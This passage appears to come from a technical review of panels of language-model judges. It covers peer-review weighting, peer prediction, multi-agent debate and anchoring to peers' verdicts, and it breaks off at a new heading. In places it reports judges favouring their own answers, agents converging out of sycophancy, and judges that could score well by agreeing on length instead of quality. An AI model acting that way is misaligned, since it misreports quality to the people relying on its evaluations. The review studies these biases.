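When the reviewers compared answers in pairs, PRE agreed with human annotators on 74.4% of the summary comparisons and 78.4% of the question comparisons, barely more than GPT-4 alone (73.7% and 78.2%). The gain was larger on a five-point scale, where PRE reached 73.3% for summaries and 69.4% for questions, against 69.6% and 63.3% for GPT-4. The pairwise differences of less than a point mean little because the annotators agreed only weakly with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46 for ratings and 0.30 for preferences).

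The exam costs money because people have to write the answer key. Auto-PRE, which Chen, Su and colleagues (2024) introduced in *An Automatic and Cost-Efficient Peer-Review Framework for Language Generation Evaluation*, replaces the exam with three tests that need no new human labels.

The consistency test swaps the order of two answers and checks whether the candidate still prefers the same one. The self-confidence test checks whether the candidate is more confident on easy comparisons than on hard ones. An easy comparison might be between summaries by GPT-4 and a much weaker model, and a hard one between summaries by GPT-4 and Claude. For open models, the measure of confidence is the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer.

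The pertinence test checks whether good writing can lead the candidate to choose an irrelevant answer. For example, the program changes the question "What do photojournalists do?" to ask about marine biologists and has a capable model answer the changed question. The candidate then chooses between this polished answer and a plainer answer to the original question.

Auto-PRE was about as accurate as PRE, which selects judges with a human exam. With seven candidate judges and three datasets, Auto-PRE's average accuracy on pairwise comparisons was 78.0%, compared with 77.7% for PRE, 77.6% for GPT-4 alone and 74.5% for a panel that admitted every candidate. Chen, Su and colleagues put the cost of Auto-PRE's exam at under $1, compared with about $115 for PRE's.

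None of the three tests directly measures whether a reviewer's verdicts are right. For example, a reviewer with a firm preference for long answers would score very well on consistency. The method also relies on some human judgement, because the strong and weak models for the easy and hard comparisons were chosen partly from a public leaderboard of human votes.

Strict admission also shrinks the panel. On the open questions, only ChatGLM-Pro and GPT-4 passed all three tests, and the pair's accuracy of 78.2% was the same as GPT-4's alone. Chen, Su and colleagues then checked how often each method favoured answers by GPT-3.5, a relative of GPT-4, over those of a small ChatGLM model.

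| Method | Excess preference for GPT-3.5, summaries | Excess preference for GPT-3.5, questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | +84% | +41% |
| Auto-PRE | +52% | +33% |
| PRE with the human exam | +43% | +17% |
| All candidates admitted | +35% | −1% |

The percentages show how much more often each method chose GPT-3.5 than humans did. Panels filtered by either exam showed less of this bias than GPT-4 alone, but more than a panel with no exam, probably because the weak reviewers had been diluting GPT-4's preferences. Selecting reviewers for skill doesn't also select them for independence. This result isn't an argument against exams, because it covers only one pair of models and the unfiltered panel was no more accurate on that pair.

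### Weights from an exam

PRE's chair gives each reviewer a weight based on its exam result. If a reviewer agreed with the humans on a share p of the exam, its weight is

w = log(p / (1 − p))

A reviewer with 60% accuracy gets a weight of about 0.41, one with 80% gets 1.39, and one that guesses gets zero. For a vote between two options, these weights give the best chance of a correct result if the reviewers' errors are independent and each reviewer is equally likely to err whichever option is correct.

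Judges A, B and C from the earlier example show what happens when that condition fails. A and B are each right 75% of the time and C is right 90% of the time, so A and B each get a weight of 1.10 and C gets 2.20. When A and B agree against C, the vote is an exact tie.

That would be the correct result if A and B were independent, because each has odds of 3 to 1 of being right, and together they would have odds of 9 to 1, the same as C's. But A and B are near-copies, so when both disagree with C, C is right 74% of the time. If a coin toss breaks the ties, the panel is right on 83.5% of items. This is better than a plain majority's 77% but worse than C's 90%, because the exam measured each judge's accuracy but not how much their errors overlapped.

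The weights made little difference once weak reviewers were excluded. PRE's results barely changed when Chu and colleagues lowered the pass mark or gave all reviewers equal weight. They fell noticeably only when the pass mark was removed and the weights were equal. The effect of weighting was similarly small in LLM-PeerReview, which estimates weights without an exam. Its variant of the Dawid-Skene method raised the average from 67.4 to 67.8.

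### Weights earned from peers

Without an exam, a model can earn its weight from the grades its own answers get. There is an obvious circularity here, because those grades come from reviewers whose weights are also unknown. The usual way out is to repeat the calculation:

1. Give every reviewer the same weight.
2. Score each model by the weighted average of the grades it received.
3. Use these scores as the reviewers' new weights.
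4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the scores stop changing.

*PRD* (2023) has a version of this idea called peer rank, which produces a ranking of the models together with weights for the reviewers, so that more capable reviewers have more influence on the vote. (Its other half has models discuss their verdicts.)

Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, apply the loop to a question with no answer key: how well a model's behaviour fits a written set of values, such as kindness. They use EigenTrust, an algorithm for rating the members of a peer-to-peer network. Each judge reads two responses to the same scenario, without knowing which models wrote them, and picks the one that fits the values better. A statistical model turns these choices into a table of trust, in which T_ij is roughly the probability that judge i would pick model j's response as the best of all. The final scores t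 satisfy

t_j = Σ t_i T_ij, summed over all judges i

so trust from a highly rated judge is worth more. Chang and colleagues give a helpful way to picture this. Suppose the models take turns as judge, and each judge appoints as its successor whichever model gave the best response. A model's score is the share of time it would spend as judge in the long run.

These methods all assume that a model that behaves or answers well is also a good judge of others. Chang and colleagues admit that this depends on the trait. They think kind models are probably better at recognising kindness, but a plain-spoken model may not be better at recognising plain speech.

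Chen, Ji and colleagues also tested having one model pick all the answers by itself, so their results allow a rough check of this assumption for ordinary questions.

| Model | Average score of its own answers | Average score of the answers it picked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.7 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 56.6 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.5 | 66.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5 | 64.7 |

The rank correlation between how well the four models solve problems and how well they judge answers is exactly zero. Mistral solved only 26.5% of the problems on MATH, a maths benchmark, but the answers it picked as a judge were right 66.4% of the time. Qwen2.5 solved 69.3% of the problems and its picks were right 66.2% of the time, so it would have scored higher by always picking its own answer. Four small models are too few to show whether the two abilities are linked in general, and the link may be stronger among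 models that differ more in ability. Still, weighting these four by the quality of their answers would have given the most weight to Qwen2.5 and the second most to Qwen2, the worst judge.

EigenBench passed one test against known answers. Fifteen models answered 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, and judges chose between pairs of answers without seeing the key. EigenBench's ranking was 12 swaps of neighbouring models away from the true one, which gives a Kendall correlation of 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match. Chang and colleagues calculate that a random ranking would come this close about once in 200,000 tries.

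But a random ranking is easy to beat. An equal-weight average of the same judgements would be a more useful comparison, since it would isolate what the earned weights add. The test also favours the method because each question had one correct option and three wrong ones, so good models tend to agree on the correct option while bad guesses scatter. If many models shared the same wrong answers, as Kohli's nine judges often did, the loop would raise those models' scores.

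These scores also depend on which other models are in the group. When Chang and colleagues added two Claude models to a group of four, Grok 4's score for kindness fell from 1501 to 1478, even after a correction that kept the average of the original four constant.

Self-grades are riskier in this loop than in a plain average, because a model that favours itself also gains influence. Suppose three models are equally good, so each deserves a third of the trust. Two of them divide their trust equally among all three, but the third gives itself 60% and the others 20% each. In a plain average, the biased model gets 42% of the trust. Repeated reweighting raises its share to 45%.

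### Weights for agreeing with others

Some methods give more weight to reviewers whose verdicts more closely match everyone else's. These methods assume that agreement is a sign of accuracy, rather than that good answerers are good judges. That assumption is reasonable if judges make independent errors and are right more often than not, because a good judge will then agree with the others more often than a bad judge will.

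Three judges, A, B and C, are a hard case for this method. A and B agree on 95% of items, and each agrees with C on 70%. In each round, every judge divides its weight between the other two in proportion to how often it agrees with them.

| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.283 |
| 2 | 0.348 | 0.348 | 0.304 |
| Final | 0.351 | 0.351 | 0.298 |

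The final weights are proportional to each judge's total agreement, which is 1.65 for A and B (0.95 + 0.70) and 1.40 for C (0.70 + 0.70). C therefore gets the least weight, even though it is the most accurate judge. In a pass-or-fail vote, these weights don't change the outcome, because any two judges still outvote the third, so the panel's accuracy stays at 77%. If the program averages the judges' scores instead, C's scores count for less than they would in an unweighted mean.

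*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) uses the consensus to correct judges instead of weighting them. Ten models answer the same prompts and judge each other's answers in pairs. Each judge's verdicts give every model an Elo rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses. A small neural network then adjusts how far each verdict moves the ratings, based partly on how closely an answer resembles the judge's own answer to the same prompt, a possible sign of self-preference. Training pulls each judge's ratings towards the average across all ten judges, so the network needs no human labels.

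On 100 new prompts with human preference labels, the correction raised the judges' average correlation with humans from 0.651 to 0.812 and reduced the spread of their ratings by 63.4%. But the plain average of the ten uncorrected judges had a correlation of 0.89. Anyone who has already run all ten judges might as well average them, so the correction seems most useful when only one judge is used.

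Zhang and colleagues also trained a version that couldn't see the judge's own answer. It made the judges agree with each other slightly more than the full method did, but their correlation with humans dropped to 0.510, lower than with no correction. This result, which they call a "false consensus", shows that making judges agree more can make their judgments worse.

The paper's theoretical argument has a related gap, because it doesn't show that the method reduces a bias all the judges share. In a simplified model, each judge's bias moves part of the way towards the average bias. Zhang and colleagues show that the total size of the biases can't grow, but the average bias stays the same. If all ten judges overrate long answers by 50 points, they will still overrate them by 50 points afterwards. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reinforce a bias that most of the judges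 share.

Agreement can also be used to train models. In *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a group of models respond to the same prompts and measured how similar each response was to the other models' responses. Their method, Genii, then trains every model to prefer the response most similar to the others over the least similar one. Genii compares whole texts, so a response can score well because its wording is typical.

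Genii's results are mixed. In a group of three models from different companies, it improved the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B on all five judging benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B improved on three but got worse on the other two, falling from 71.1% to 66.2% on one. The abstract of the version published in July 2026 says that Genii outperforms judges trained on labelled data. Genii's Qwen did so on all five benchmarks, but its Llama scored lower on all five than the Llama judge trained on labels from a larger model.

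Training had a more encouraging effect on self-preference. On trivia questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong and another model got right, Qwen picked its own answer 70.1% of the time before training and 49.2% after. But in a group of three Qwen models of different sizes, the largest model's rate rose from 21.4% to 31.1%.

A judge trained to respond like its peers may also be less useful on a panel with them. If the training makes their errors more alike, the panel will have fewer effective votes, even if each judge becomes more accurate. Liu and colleagues measure accuracy and self-preference, neither of which would show whether the judges' errors had become more alike.

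### Peer prediction

Economists face a similar problem when they want to pay people for honest reviews but nobody can check whether a review is true. Peer prediction is a family of methods that score reviewers by how informative their reports are about other reviewers' reports. Scoring them on agreement alone wouldn't work, because reviewers could always agree by passing everything.

One version for pass-or-fail verdicts subtracts the agreement that two judges would reach without looking at the same answer:

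score = P(same verdict on the same answer) − P(same verdict on two different answers)

This is the numerator of Cohen's kappa. Suppose half of all answers are good, and each judge is equally likely to be wrong about good and bad ones. C then gets its highest score with A by reporting honestly, which gives 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. If C passes everything, its score is 0.50 − 0.50 = 0, and if it reverses all its verdicts, its score is 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20.

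Honest reporting is the best choice under two main conditions. The other judge must also be honest, and the two judges' observations must be positively correlated, so that when C finds an answer good, A is more likely than usual to pass it. With more than two labels, the second condition is stricter, because when one judge sees a label, the other must be more likely to report that label and less likely to report each of the others. The program must also hide from the judges which answers it will use for the baseline, or they could behave differently on those.

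For language models, the incentive only matters if developers use the score as a reward in training. Otherwise the score is another way to calculate weights, and shared errors affect it even more than they affect simple agreement. A and B score 0.45 with each other, and each scores 0.20 with C. Their totals are 0.65, 0.65 and 0.40, which gives weights of 0.382, 0.382 and 0.235. C's weight was 0.298 under simple agreement. Subtracting chance agreement increased C's disadvantage because C had less agreement to begin with.

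Judges could even score higher by ignoring quality. Suppose half the answers are longer than 200 words, and every judge passes those and fails the rest. The judges would agree on every answer, and each pair would score 1 − 0.50 = 0.50, more than any honest pair in the example. Similar training could give them this habit without any coordination.

The formula rewards judges for agreeing, whatever the reason, so it measures accuracy only if they agree mainly because of the quality of the answers. Comparing verdicts only among answers of similar length would remove the reward for judging by length, but evaluators would first have to suspect that length was the problem.

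## Judges that discuss a case before the verdict

Voting and weighting use each judge's verdict but not its reasons. In a discussion, a judge that detects an invented citation can point it out, and the others can check it. But once the judges have read each other's arguments, their verdicts are no longer independent evidence.

Systems of this kind have existed since 2023, when *PRD* proposed discussion alongside peer ranking. ChatEval (2023) gives its agents different roles. According to *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), its "general public" agents make a first judgement, discuss it and issue the verdict, while its "referee" agents act as critics or experts and challenge the reasoning. Researchers often call such an exchange a debate, even if no agent has to take an opposing side. Of the debate systems surveyed in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), 20.6% continue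 until all agents agree, and 13.4% have a separate judge weigh the arguments.

### One case, message by message

*CollabEval* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that combines separate judgements, discussion and a final judge. For example, three judges could use it to grade an answer claiming that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis.

1. Each judge grades the answer separately and returns a score, its confidence and a justification. A gives 1, B gives 2 and C gives 4.
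2. A program checks for consensus. If the scores matched, the process would end here.
3. Since they don't, the program puts the judges in a random order, say B, C, A. B reads all three first judgements and returns an updated score and confidence, with the points on which it agrees or disagrees with the others.
4. C reads the same material plus B's update, and then A reads everything so far. Each returns an update of its own.
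5. The program checks again. If the judges now agree, it returns their score. If nobody's verdict has changed, or three rounds have passed, the case goes to a final judge. Otherwise another round begins.
6. The final judge, a stronger model, reads the whole record and decides alone.

The judges make only their first judgements without seeing each other's. In the discussion, B's update can influence both C and A, while A speaks too late to influence anyone in that round. Shuffling the order between cases gives each judge a turn at speaking early, but within any one case the early speakers still have more influence.

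The early consensus check saves money, but it keeps the judges from discussing any error they all share. Every unanimous mistake by Kohli's nine judges would have passed this check.

Qian and colleagues tested CollabEval with four judges (Mistral Large, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the final judge. On 1,600 news summaries, its relevance scores matched the human ones 49.5% of the time, against 47.7% for the best single judge they list. It was also slightly ahead on coherence (40.4% against 38.9%) and fluency (46.9% against 46.8%). But on consistency (whether the summary sticks to the facts in the article), Mistral Large alone reached 55.9% and CollabEval 48.2%. This contradicts their claim that CollabEval consistently outperforms single judges. On two sets of 1,000 chatbot comparisons, it beat the best listed judge by 0.5 and 1.0 percentage points,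 or five and ten comparisons.

Even these small gains may not come from the discussion. The paper doesn't compare CollabEval with a plain vote among the same four judges, or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet judging alone, and either might have done as well. More discussion didn't help much either. Accuracy on relevance was 49.4% with one round, 49.5% with two and 48.5% with three.

The paper compares CollabEval with a round table, in which one randomly chosen judge gives its verdict and the others respond in turn. The round table was 2.5 and 2.8 points less accurate than CollabEval on the chatbot comparisons, and less accurate than most of the single judges listed. This may be a reason to collect blind judgements first, but the round table also lacked CollabEval's strong final judge.

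### Two theories of discussion

The best-developed argument for discussion comes from Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, who set out to prove that it beats a majority vote. In their model, a judge's verdict depends on how it understands the task. Write θ for one possible understanding, x for the task and z₁ to zₙ for the responses the judge has read. The judge's belief in θ is then proportional to

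P(θ) × P(x | θ) × P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(zₙ | θ)

so each response shifts the judge towards whichever understanding makes that response most likely.

Hu and colleagues conclude that, under certain assumptions, accuracy rises in every round and ends above that of a vote on the first judgements. They assume that the correct understanding leads to the right verdict more often than any other, that it fits the task best, and that no judge rules it out from the start. They also assume that the responses are independent once the understanding is fixed, and that at least one first response fits the correct understanding better than it fits any other.

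One of the proof's two gaps is that it shows a good response helps compared with the same discussion without it, but not that the good response outweighs the bad ones. Suppose one response is twice as likely under the correct understanding as under a wrong one, and six others are twice as likely under the wrong one. Together, the seven responses multiply the odds on the correct understanding by 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 1/32. Unless the task itself very strongly favors the correct understanding, the judges will become less accurate.

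The other gap is in the proof's comparison with voting, which assumes that the first majority vote is hardly more accurate than the average judge. By Condorcet's theorem, the vote can be much more accurate when judges err independently. If seven such judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 87.4% of the time. If discussion then raised every judge to 80% and left them unanimous, their shared verdict would be right 80% of the time, less often than the first vote.

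*Debate or Vote* (Choi et al., 2025) takes the opposite view and models debate as a process that leaves expected correctness unchanged. In a simple process with this property, each judge replaces its verdict in every round with that of a randomly chosen panel member. If 70% of the verdicts are right at the start, each judge has a 70% chance of copying a right one, so average accuracy stays at 70%. The judges will eventually all agree. But their unanimous verdict will also be right only 70% of the time, so the panel loses the 17.4 points that a vote before the discussion would have gained.

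The two theories differ on whether correct arguments are more convincing than wrong ones. In Hu and colleagues' model, a response carries information about the truth, so a minority with good reasons can win. In the copying model, a verdict spreads only in proportion to how many judges already hold it. For discussion to be more accurate than a vote, judges must change from wrong to right more often than from right to wrong, and by enough to make up for the independence they lose.

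### Discussion compared with a majority vote

Hu and colleagues tested their method on six benchmarks with known answers. Each panel had seven copies of the same model. In each round, the copies read the discussion so far and could revise their verdicts. Discussion ended early if all seven agreed; otherwise, the majority decided after ten rounds. The table shows how many percentage points discussion gained or lost on the four text benchmarks, compared with a majority vote.

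| Benchmark | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar (which answer follows the instruction) | +1.0 | +3.6 | +2.3 | +4.1 |
| JudgeBench (which answer is better) | +2.1 | +0.2 | −1.9 | +1.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | +1.5 | −3.9 | +1.4 | +2.3 |
| BIG-Bench (plausible statements about sport) | +0.3 | −4.4 | −7.8 | +0.8 |

Most of these differences could be due to chance, because the paper gives uncertainties of about 2 to 4 points for each accuracy figure. They are more informative taken together, because discussion helped all four models on LLMBar and helped Gemini, the strongest model, on all six benchmarks, including two with images.

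Hu and colleagues attribute the mixed results to task difficulty. They expect discussion to help on complex tasks where first judgements vary, and a vote to be enough on easy ones. This doesn't explain Llama's result on BIG-Bench, where discussion was less accurate (74.0%) than a single judgement (78.7%) or a vote. If Llama's copies had adopted one another's answers at random, average accuracy wouldn't have fallen, so its wrong arguments must have been more convincing to them than its right ones.

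Seven copies of one model also have little independence even before they discuss a case, so discussion can't reduce it much. In these tests, voting was at most 3.1 points more accurate than a single judgement, compared with 17.4 points in the example with independent judges. Discussion might do less well against voting if the judges' errors overlapped less.

Since discussion is expensive, Hu and colleagues also developed a test for when to stop. For each item in a batch, they count how many of the k judges are right. They then describe the spread of these counts in round t with a mixture of two Beta-Binomial distributions:

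S_t ~ w · BB(k, α₁, β₁) + (1 − w) · BB(k, α₂, β₂)

A Beta-Binomial distribution allows some items to be much harder than others. Each item has its own chance that a judge is right, which comes from a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. The number of the k judges who are right then follows a binomial distribution with that chance. A mixture of two Beta-Binomials, with weight w on the first, can represent a batch in which the judges are nearly all right on some items and nearly all wrong on others.

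After each round, the program fits the mixture and measures the largest gap (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic) between the new cumulative curve and the previous one. The discussion stops when this gap stays below 0.05 for two rounds in a row. In the tests, it stopped after two to eight rounds, and accuracy was at most about one point lower than after the full ten rounds.

The formula counts correct verdicts, so it needs an answer key, which a panel in real use doesn't have. A developer could still run it on items with known answers to choose a fixed number of rounds for similar tasks. But the test detects only when the counts have stopped changing, which can happen even when most judges are wrong.

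### How discussion affects known biases

Ma and colleagues studied whether discussion makes judges more or less sensitive to things that shouldn't affect a verdict. They used 480 pairs of answers from MT-Bench and 439 from a dataset of human preferences. A judge scored both answers, then a critic read the judge's assessment and gave its own. The prompt encouraged the critic to disagree. The judge could then revise or keep its scores, and its verdict was final after three rounds.

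The researchers ran each case twice, once with the original prompt and once with an altered one. They swapped the order of the answers, lengthened one of them, added a claim that most people preferred one, or told the judge to reason through the task first. The consistency rate is the share of cases in which the verdict stayed the same.

Consistency fell after the first exchange in all 72 combinations of models, datasets and prompt changes, by about 8 points on average. The drop was largest for the instruction to reason first (about 11 points) and smallest for the claim about what most people preferred (about 4). Bigger models also became less consistent. When DeepSeek-V3 debated a copy of itself on MT-Bench, its consistency after a swap fell from 82.1% to 71.5%. The second and third rounds made little further difference.

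Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but part of the drop in consistency could be noise. A critic told to disagree may change a verdict in one run and not in the next, even with the same prompt. If a judge is consistent 80% of the time and each debate then reverses its choice on a random 7.5% of cases, consistency will fall to about 72% with no added bias. Running the unchanged prompt twice would show how much of the drop comes from noise. Consistency also doesn't show whether the verdicts became less accurate, since a judge can be consistently wrong.

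A critic can also pass on a good property, such as consistency when the order of the answers is swapped. Ma and colleagues used an older Qwen model as the critic and applied PINE, which changes how a model processes its input so that the order of the answers can't affect it. With this critic, GPT-4o-mini's consistency after a swap on MT-Bench rose to 83.1% by the third round, compared with 79.3% when it judged alone and 64.8% when it debated a copy of itself. Llama 3.3 70B benefited less, and on the preference dataset it remained less consistent than when judging alone.

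### Letting only one judge read the others

A meta-judge issues the final verdict after reading the verdicts of judges that never see each other's work, so it is the only model that other judges can influence. CollabEval's final judge has a similar role, but the judges whose verdicts it reads have already discussed the case.

Ma and colleagues tested the meta-judge in two modes. In "select" mode, it picks the best judgement from the pool, while in "conclude" mode it reads them all and writes its own. The researchers shuffled the judgements so that a preference for the first one wouldn't affect the results.

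Both versions were slightly less consistent than a single judge, by 1.4 points on average. The loss was significant with two judgements in the pool, but not with three or four. When GPT-4o-mini wrote its own verdict after reading four judgements, its consistency after a swap on the preference dataset rose from 79.3% to 85.4%. The average difference between conclude mode and select mode was only 0.4 points and not statistically significant, although according to the paper's introduction, conclude mode reduces bias more.

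The comparison with debate is not entirely fair, because the judges in the pool were not told to disagree. Still, it gives some support for letting one judge read what the others wrote instead of having them all respond to each other.

But a meta-judge has to recognise a good judgement, which may be difficult. In select mode, the meta-judges picked the PINE model's judgement less often than they would have by chance. Ma and colleagues suggest that the meta-judges may prefer compelling explanations, or that the older Qwen model behind PINE wrote weaker ones. Adding PINE's judgement to the pool did little to improve consistency.

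### Scoring essays and summaries

A judge can often check whether an answer follows an instruction, but the quality of an essay is partly a matter of taste. In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested discussion on this kind of task, using 600 Korean essays and 700 English summaries that human raters had scored on several criteria. The judges were six models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o families.

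In the main set-up, two copies of the same model act as a strict judge and a lenient one. They first score the text separately. In four further rounds, each reads the other's latest scores and reasons, then can revise its own. The final score is the average of the two judges' scores. The other set-ups remove the roles, the discussion or the visible scores to show which part matters. In the table, the error is the root mean square difference from the human score on a five-point scale, and the rank correlation measures how well the judges put the texts in order.

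| Set-up | Error, essays | Rank correlation, essays | Error, summaries | Rank correlation, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge without a role | 0.644 | 0.504 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
| One strict judge | 0.973 | 0.499 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
| One lenient judge | 0.582 | 0.478 | 0.498 | 0.417 |
| Two neutral judges in discussion | 0.733 | 0.451 | 0.687 | 0.447 |
| Strict and lenient judges in discussion | 0.935 | 0.424 | 0.813 | 0.409 |
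| The same, with scores hidden | 1.040 | 0.399 | 0.994 | 0.368 |

The single judge without a role had the best rank correlation on both tasks, and every discussion had a larger error. The lenient judge's smaller error is probably a side effect of the human raters' generous scores, which averaged 3.49 for essays and 4.29 for summaries. Almost anything that raised the judges' scores would have brought them closer to the human scores.

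Song and colleagues blame the judges' roles more than the discussion. Alone, the strict judge gave the essays an average of 2.73 and the lenient one 3.57. The midpoint is 3.15, but the average after discussion was 2.90, so the strict judge had more influence than the lenient one. On summaries, the average after discussion was 0.12 points below the midpoint, compared with 0.25 on essays.

The prompts' wording may explain some of this. In the essay discussions, the lenient judge had to lower any high score it had given without evidence, whereas the strict judge was allowed, but not required, to raise scores that were too low. The instructions for summaries were more even, and the strict judge's pull was about half as strong there.

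The rank correlations also suggest that discussion did more harm than Song and colleagues say. Without discussion, the strict judge ranked the texts almost as well as the judge without a role. Its main fault was deducting too many points, which calibration could correct, but calibration could not correct a wrong order. On essays, the strict role alone lowered the rank correlation by 0.005, discussion between neutral judges by 0.053, and the two together by 0.080.

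The result for neutral judges also needs careful interpretation. Both judges were copies of the same model with the same prompt and no random sampling, so their first judgements should have been almost identical. This makes the setup closer to a judge rereading its own opinion than to a discussion. About three quarters of the added error on essays came from one model, Gemma 3 12B. The largest Qwen model did better on both tasks with neutral discussion than alone.

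Song and colleagues tried giving the strict and lenient roles to different models, but none of the four combinations they tested had a smaller error than the best single judge. The error depended heavily on which model was the strict judge. On essays, it was 0.746 with Gemma 3 27B as the strict judge and Qwen3.5-9B as the lenient one, and 1.143 with the roles swapped.

*MADRAG* (2026) reports similar trouble with negative arguments in another essay-scoring system, where an advocate and a skeptic argue about an essay before a judge scores it. When the judge read only the skeptic's side, its agreement with the reference scores was close to zero. A second round of debate also lowered agreement sharply, so the system uses only one.

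Song and colleagues suspected that the visible scores caused anchoring. Hiding them made the results worse on average and left the judges' scores further apart, so Song and colleagues concluded that seeing scores helps judges coordinate. But the program also removed every number from the written reasons, which may have made the reasons harder to follow. Experiments that show a judge a single peer score test anchoring more directly.

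### When agreement rises without accuracy

When Song and colleagues had judges discuss their scores, agreement between the judges was a poor indicator of accuracy. The strict and lenient copies of Qwen3.5-9B started one point apart on essays and were only 0.09 apart after one exchange, but their final error was 1.077, compared with 0.640 for the same model judging alone. The two copies of Gemma 3 4B stayed about 0.6 points apart, and their error was the same as a single judge's.

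Hu and colleagues saw the same convergence on questions with known answers. On JudgeBench, the number of correct judges varied widely at first, but by the second round of discussion usually all seven were right or all were wrong. Gemma 3 4B's final verdict was right on only 56.7% of these items, little better than guessing, so its judges' unanimity was a poor reason to trust the verdict.

Rewarding agreement can make this worse. *Diagnostic Study of LLM Multi-Agent Debates* argues that pushing for consensus deepens the problem if agents agree out of sycophancy or because one of them dominates. A useful precaution is to measure agreement and accuracy separately. For questions on which the agents initially disagree, *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports how often they become unanimous and, where there is a known answer, how often their consensus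 is correct.

Discussion is therefore most likely to help when judges can check each other's arguments against the text, such as when deciding whether an answer follows an instruction, and are capable enough to tell good arguments from bad ones. For scoring essays and summaries, a single judge with a neutral prompt is the better default on this evidence. The gains of Gemini and the largest Qwen model suggest that stronger judges may benefit more from discussion, but these experiments used small or older models, so they can't show how much today's best models would gain.

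## How a visible peer judgement shifts a judge's verdict

In a discussion, a judge reads other judges' scores, reasons and replies together, so it is hard to tell which of them changed its verdict. Simpler experiments add one thing to the prompt, such as an earlier score or a claim about what most people think, and measure how far the verdict moves. A judge should become less sure when another competent judge disagrees, so we need to know how much less before we can call a shift a fault.

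### How far a judge should move

Suppose a judge is 80% sure that an answer deserves a pass, and then learns that another judge failed it. The other judge is right 65% of the time on items like this one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, is easiest to use with odds:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the verdict is right) / P(evidence if the verdict is wrong)

The judge's initial odds that the answer deserves a pass are 4 to 1, or 80% confidence. The peer had a 35% chance of failing an answer that deserves a pass and a 65% chance of failing one that doesn't. Its fail verdict therefore lowers the odds to 4 × 0.35/0.65, or about 2.15 to 1, which is 68% confidence. Each further independent dissent multiplies the odds by 0.35/0.65 again.

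| Dissenting peers | Confidence if they judged independently | Confidence if they copied one another |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| One | 68% | 68% |
| Two | 54% | 68% |
| Three | 38% | 68% |

A judge should change its verdict in response to three independent dissents, but not three copies of the same dissent, because the second and third copies add no information.

Real peers are somewhere in between. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so the ten provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. By the same formula, three dissenting peers with that correlation are equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones, which should leave our judge at roughly 52%.

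A peer that tends to make the same mistakes as the judge will rarely be right when the judge is wrong, so its dissent is weaker evidence that the judge has made a mistake. If the correlation between their errors is 0.21, one dissent should lower the judge's confidence only to about 73%.

A judge whose confidence in its verdict drops from 80% to 68% after one peer disagrees has used the evidence well. If its confidence drops to 40%, most of the change is anchoring. The same reasoning applies to scores. A judge may reasonably move its score part of the way towards a peer's, by an amount that depends on how reliable the peer is, but it should give no weight to a score picked at random.

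Prompts rarely state how accurate the peers are or whether they worked separately, so a judge has to guess the two things that matter most in weighing their verdicts.

### When judges read earlier verdicts in turn

Even judges that follow Bayes' rule can mislead each other if they vote one after another. Suppose passes and fails are equally common, and each judge's own reading of an answer is right 65% of the time, independently of the others. Each judge sees all the earlier verdicts and relies on its own reading when the evidence is evenly balanced.

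Suppose the first two judges both pass the answer. The third judge's own assessment is a fail, but two assessments outweigh one, so it votes to pass. The fourth can infer that the third would have voted to pass regardless of its own assessment, so the third vote adds no information. The fourth therefore also has two assessments to weigh against its own, and it votes to pass even if its own is a fail. Every later judge does the same for the same reason. Economists call this an information cascade.

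If each judge alone is right 65% of the time, the first two verdicts match 54.5% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²), and 22.5% of those matches are wrong. If the two verdicts differ, they cancel out and the next two judges start afresh. A long line of judges will therefore settle on the right verdict only 77.5% of the time, no matter how many join. A majority of nine blind judges would be right 82.8% of the time, and a larger blind panel would do better.

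Each of these judges moves exactly as far as the evidence warrants, so none is anchored. The panel still loses accuracy because the later judges' own readings are never recorded. Nine matching verdicts may reflect the evidence of only two judges, and a reader can't tell this from the verdicts alone. Collecting every judge's verdict before any judge sees another's would preserve this evidence.

It is less clear how readily language models form cascades. According to *Steering the Herd* (2025), models underreact to new information that fits their beliefs and overreact to information that contradicts them. They therefore need a stronger public consensus than a perfect Bayesian would before they ignore their own evidence.

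*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) provides contrary evidence. Its agents recommended items while seeing which ones other agents were recommending. The paper compared them with people in the 2006 Music Lab experiment, who could see how often others had downloaded each song. Under weak social influence, the agents' recommendations shifted from their independent ones about nine times as far as people's choices had, and under strong influence, four times as far. Models that reason before answering shifted much less than the others, and GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence.

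The comparison with humans is only rough, since the tasks and the presentation differed. The two results are compatible, because a model can respond sensibly to a clear private signal and still follow the majority when it has only a vague preference. Checking a sum is probably more like the first case and grading an essay more like the second, but neither experiment tested judges that grade answers.

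### An earlier score in the prompt

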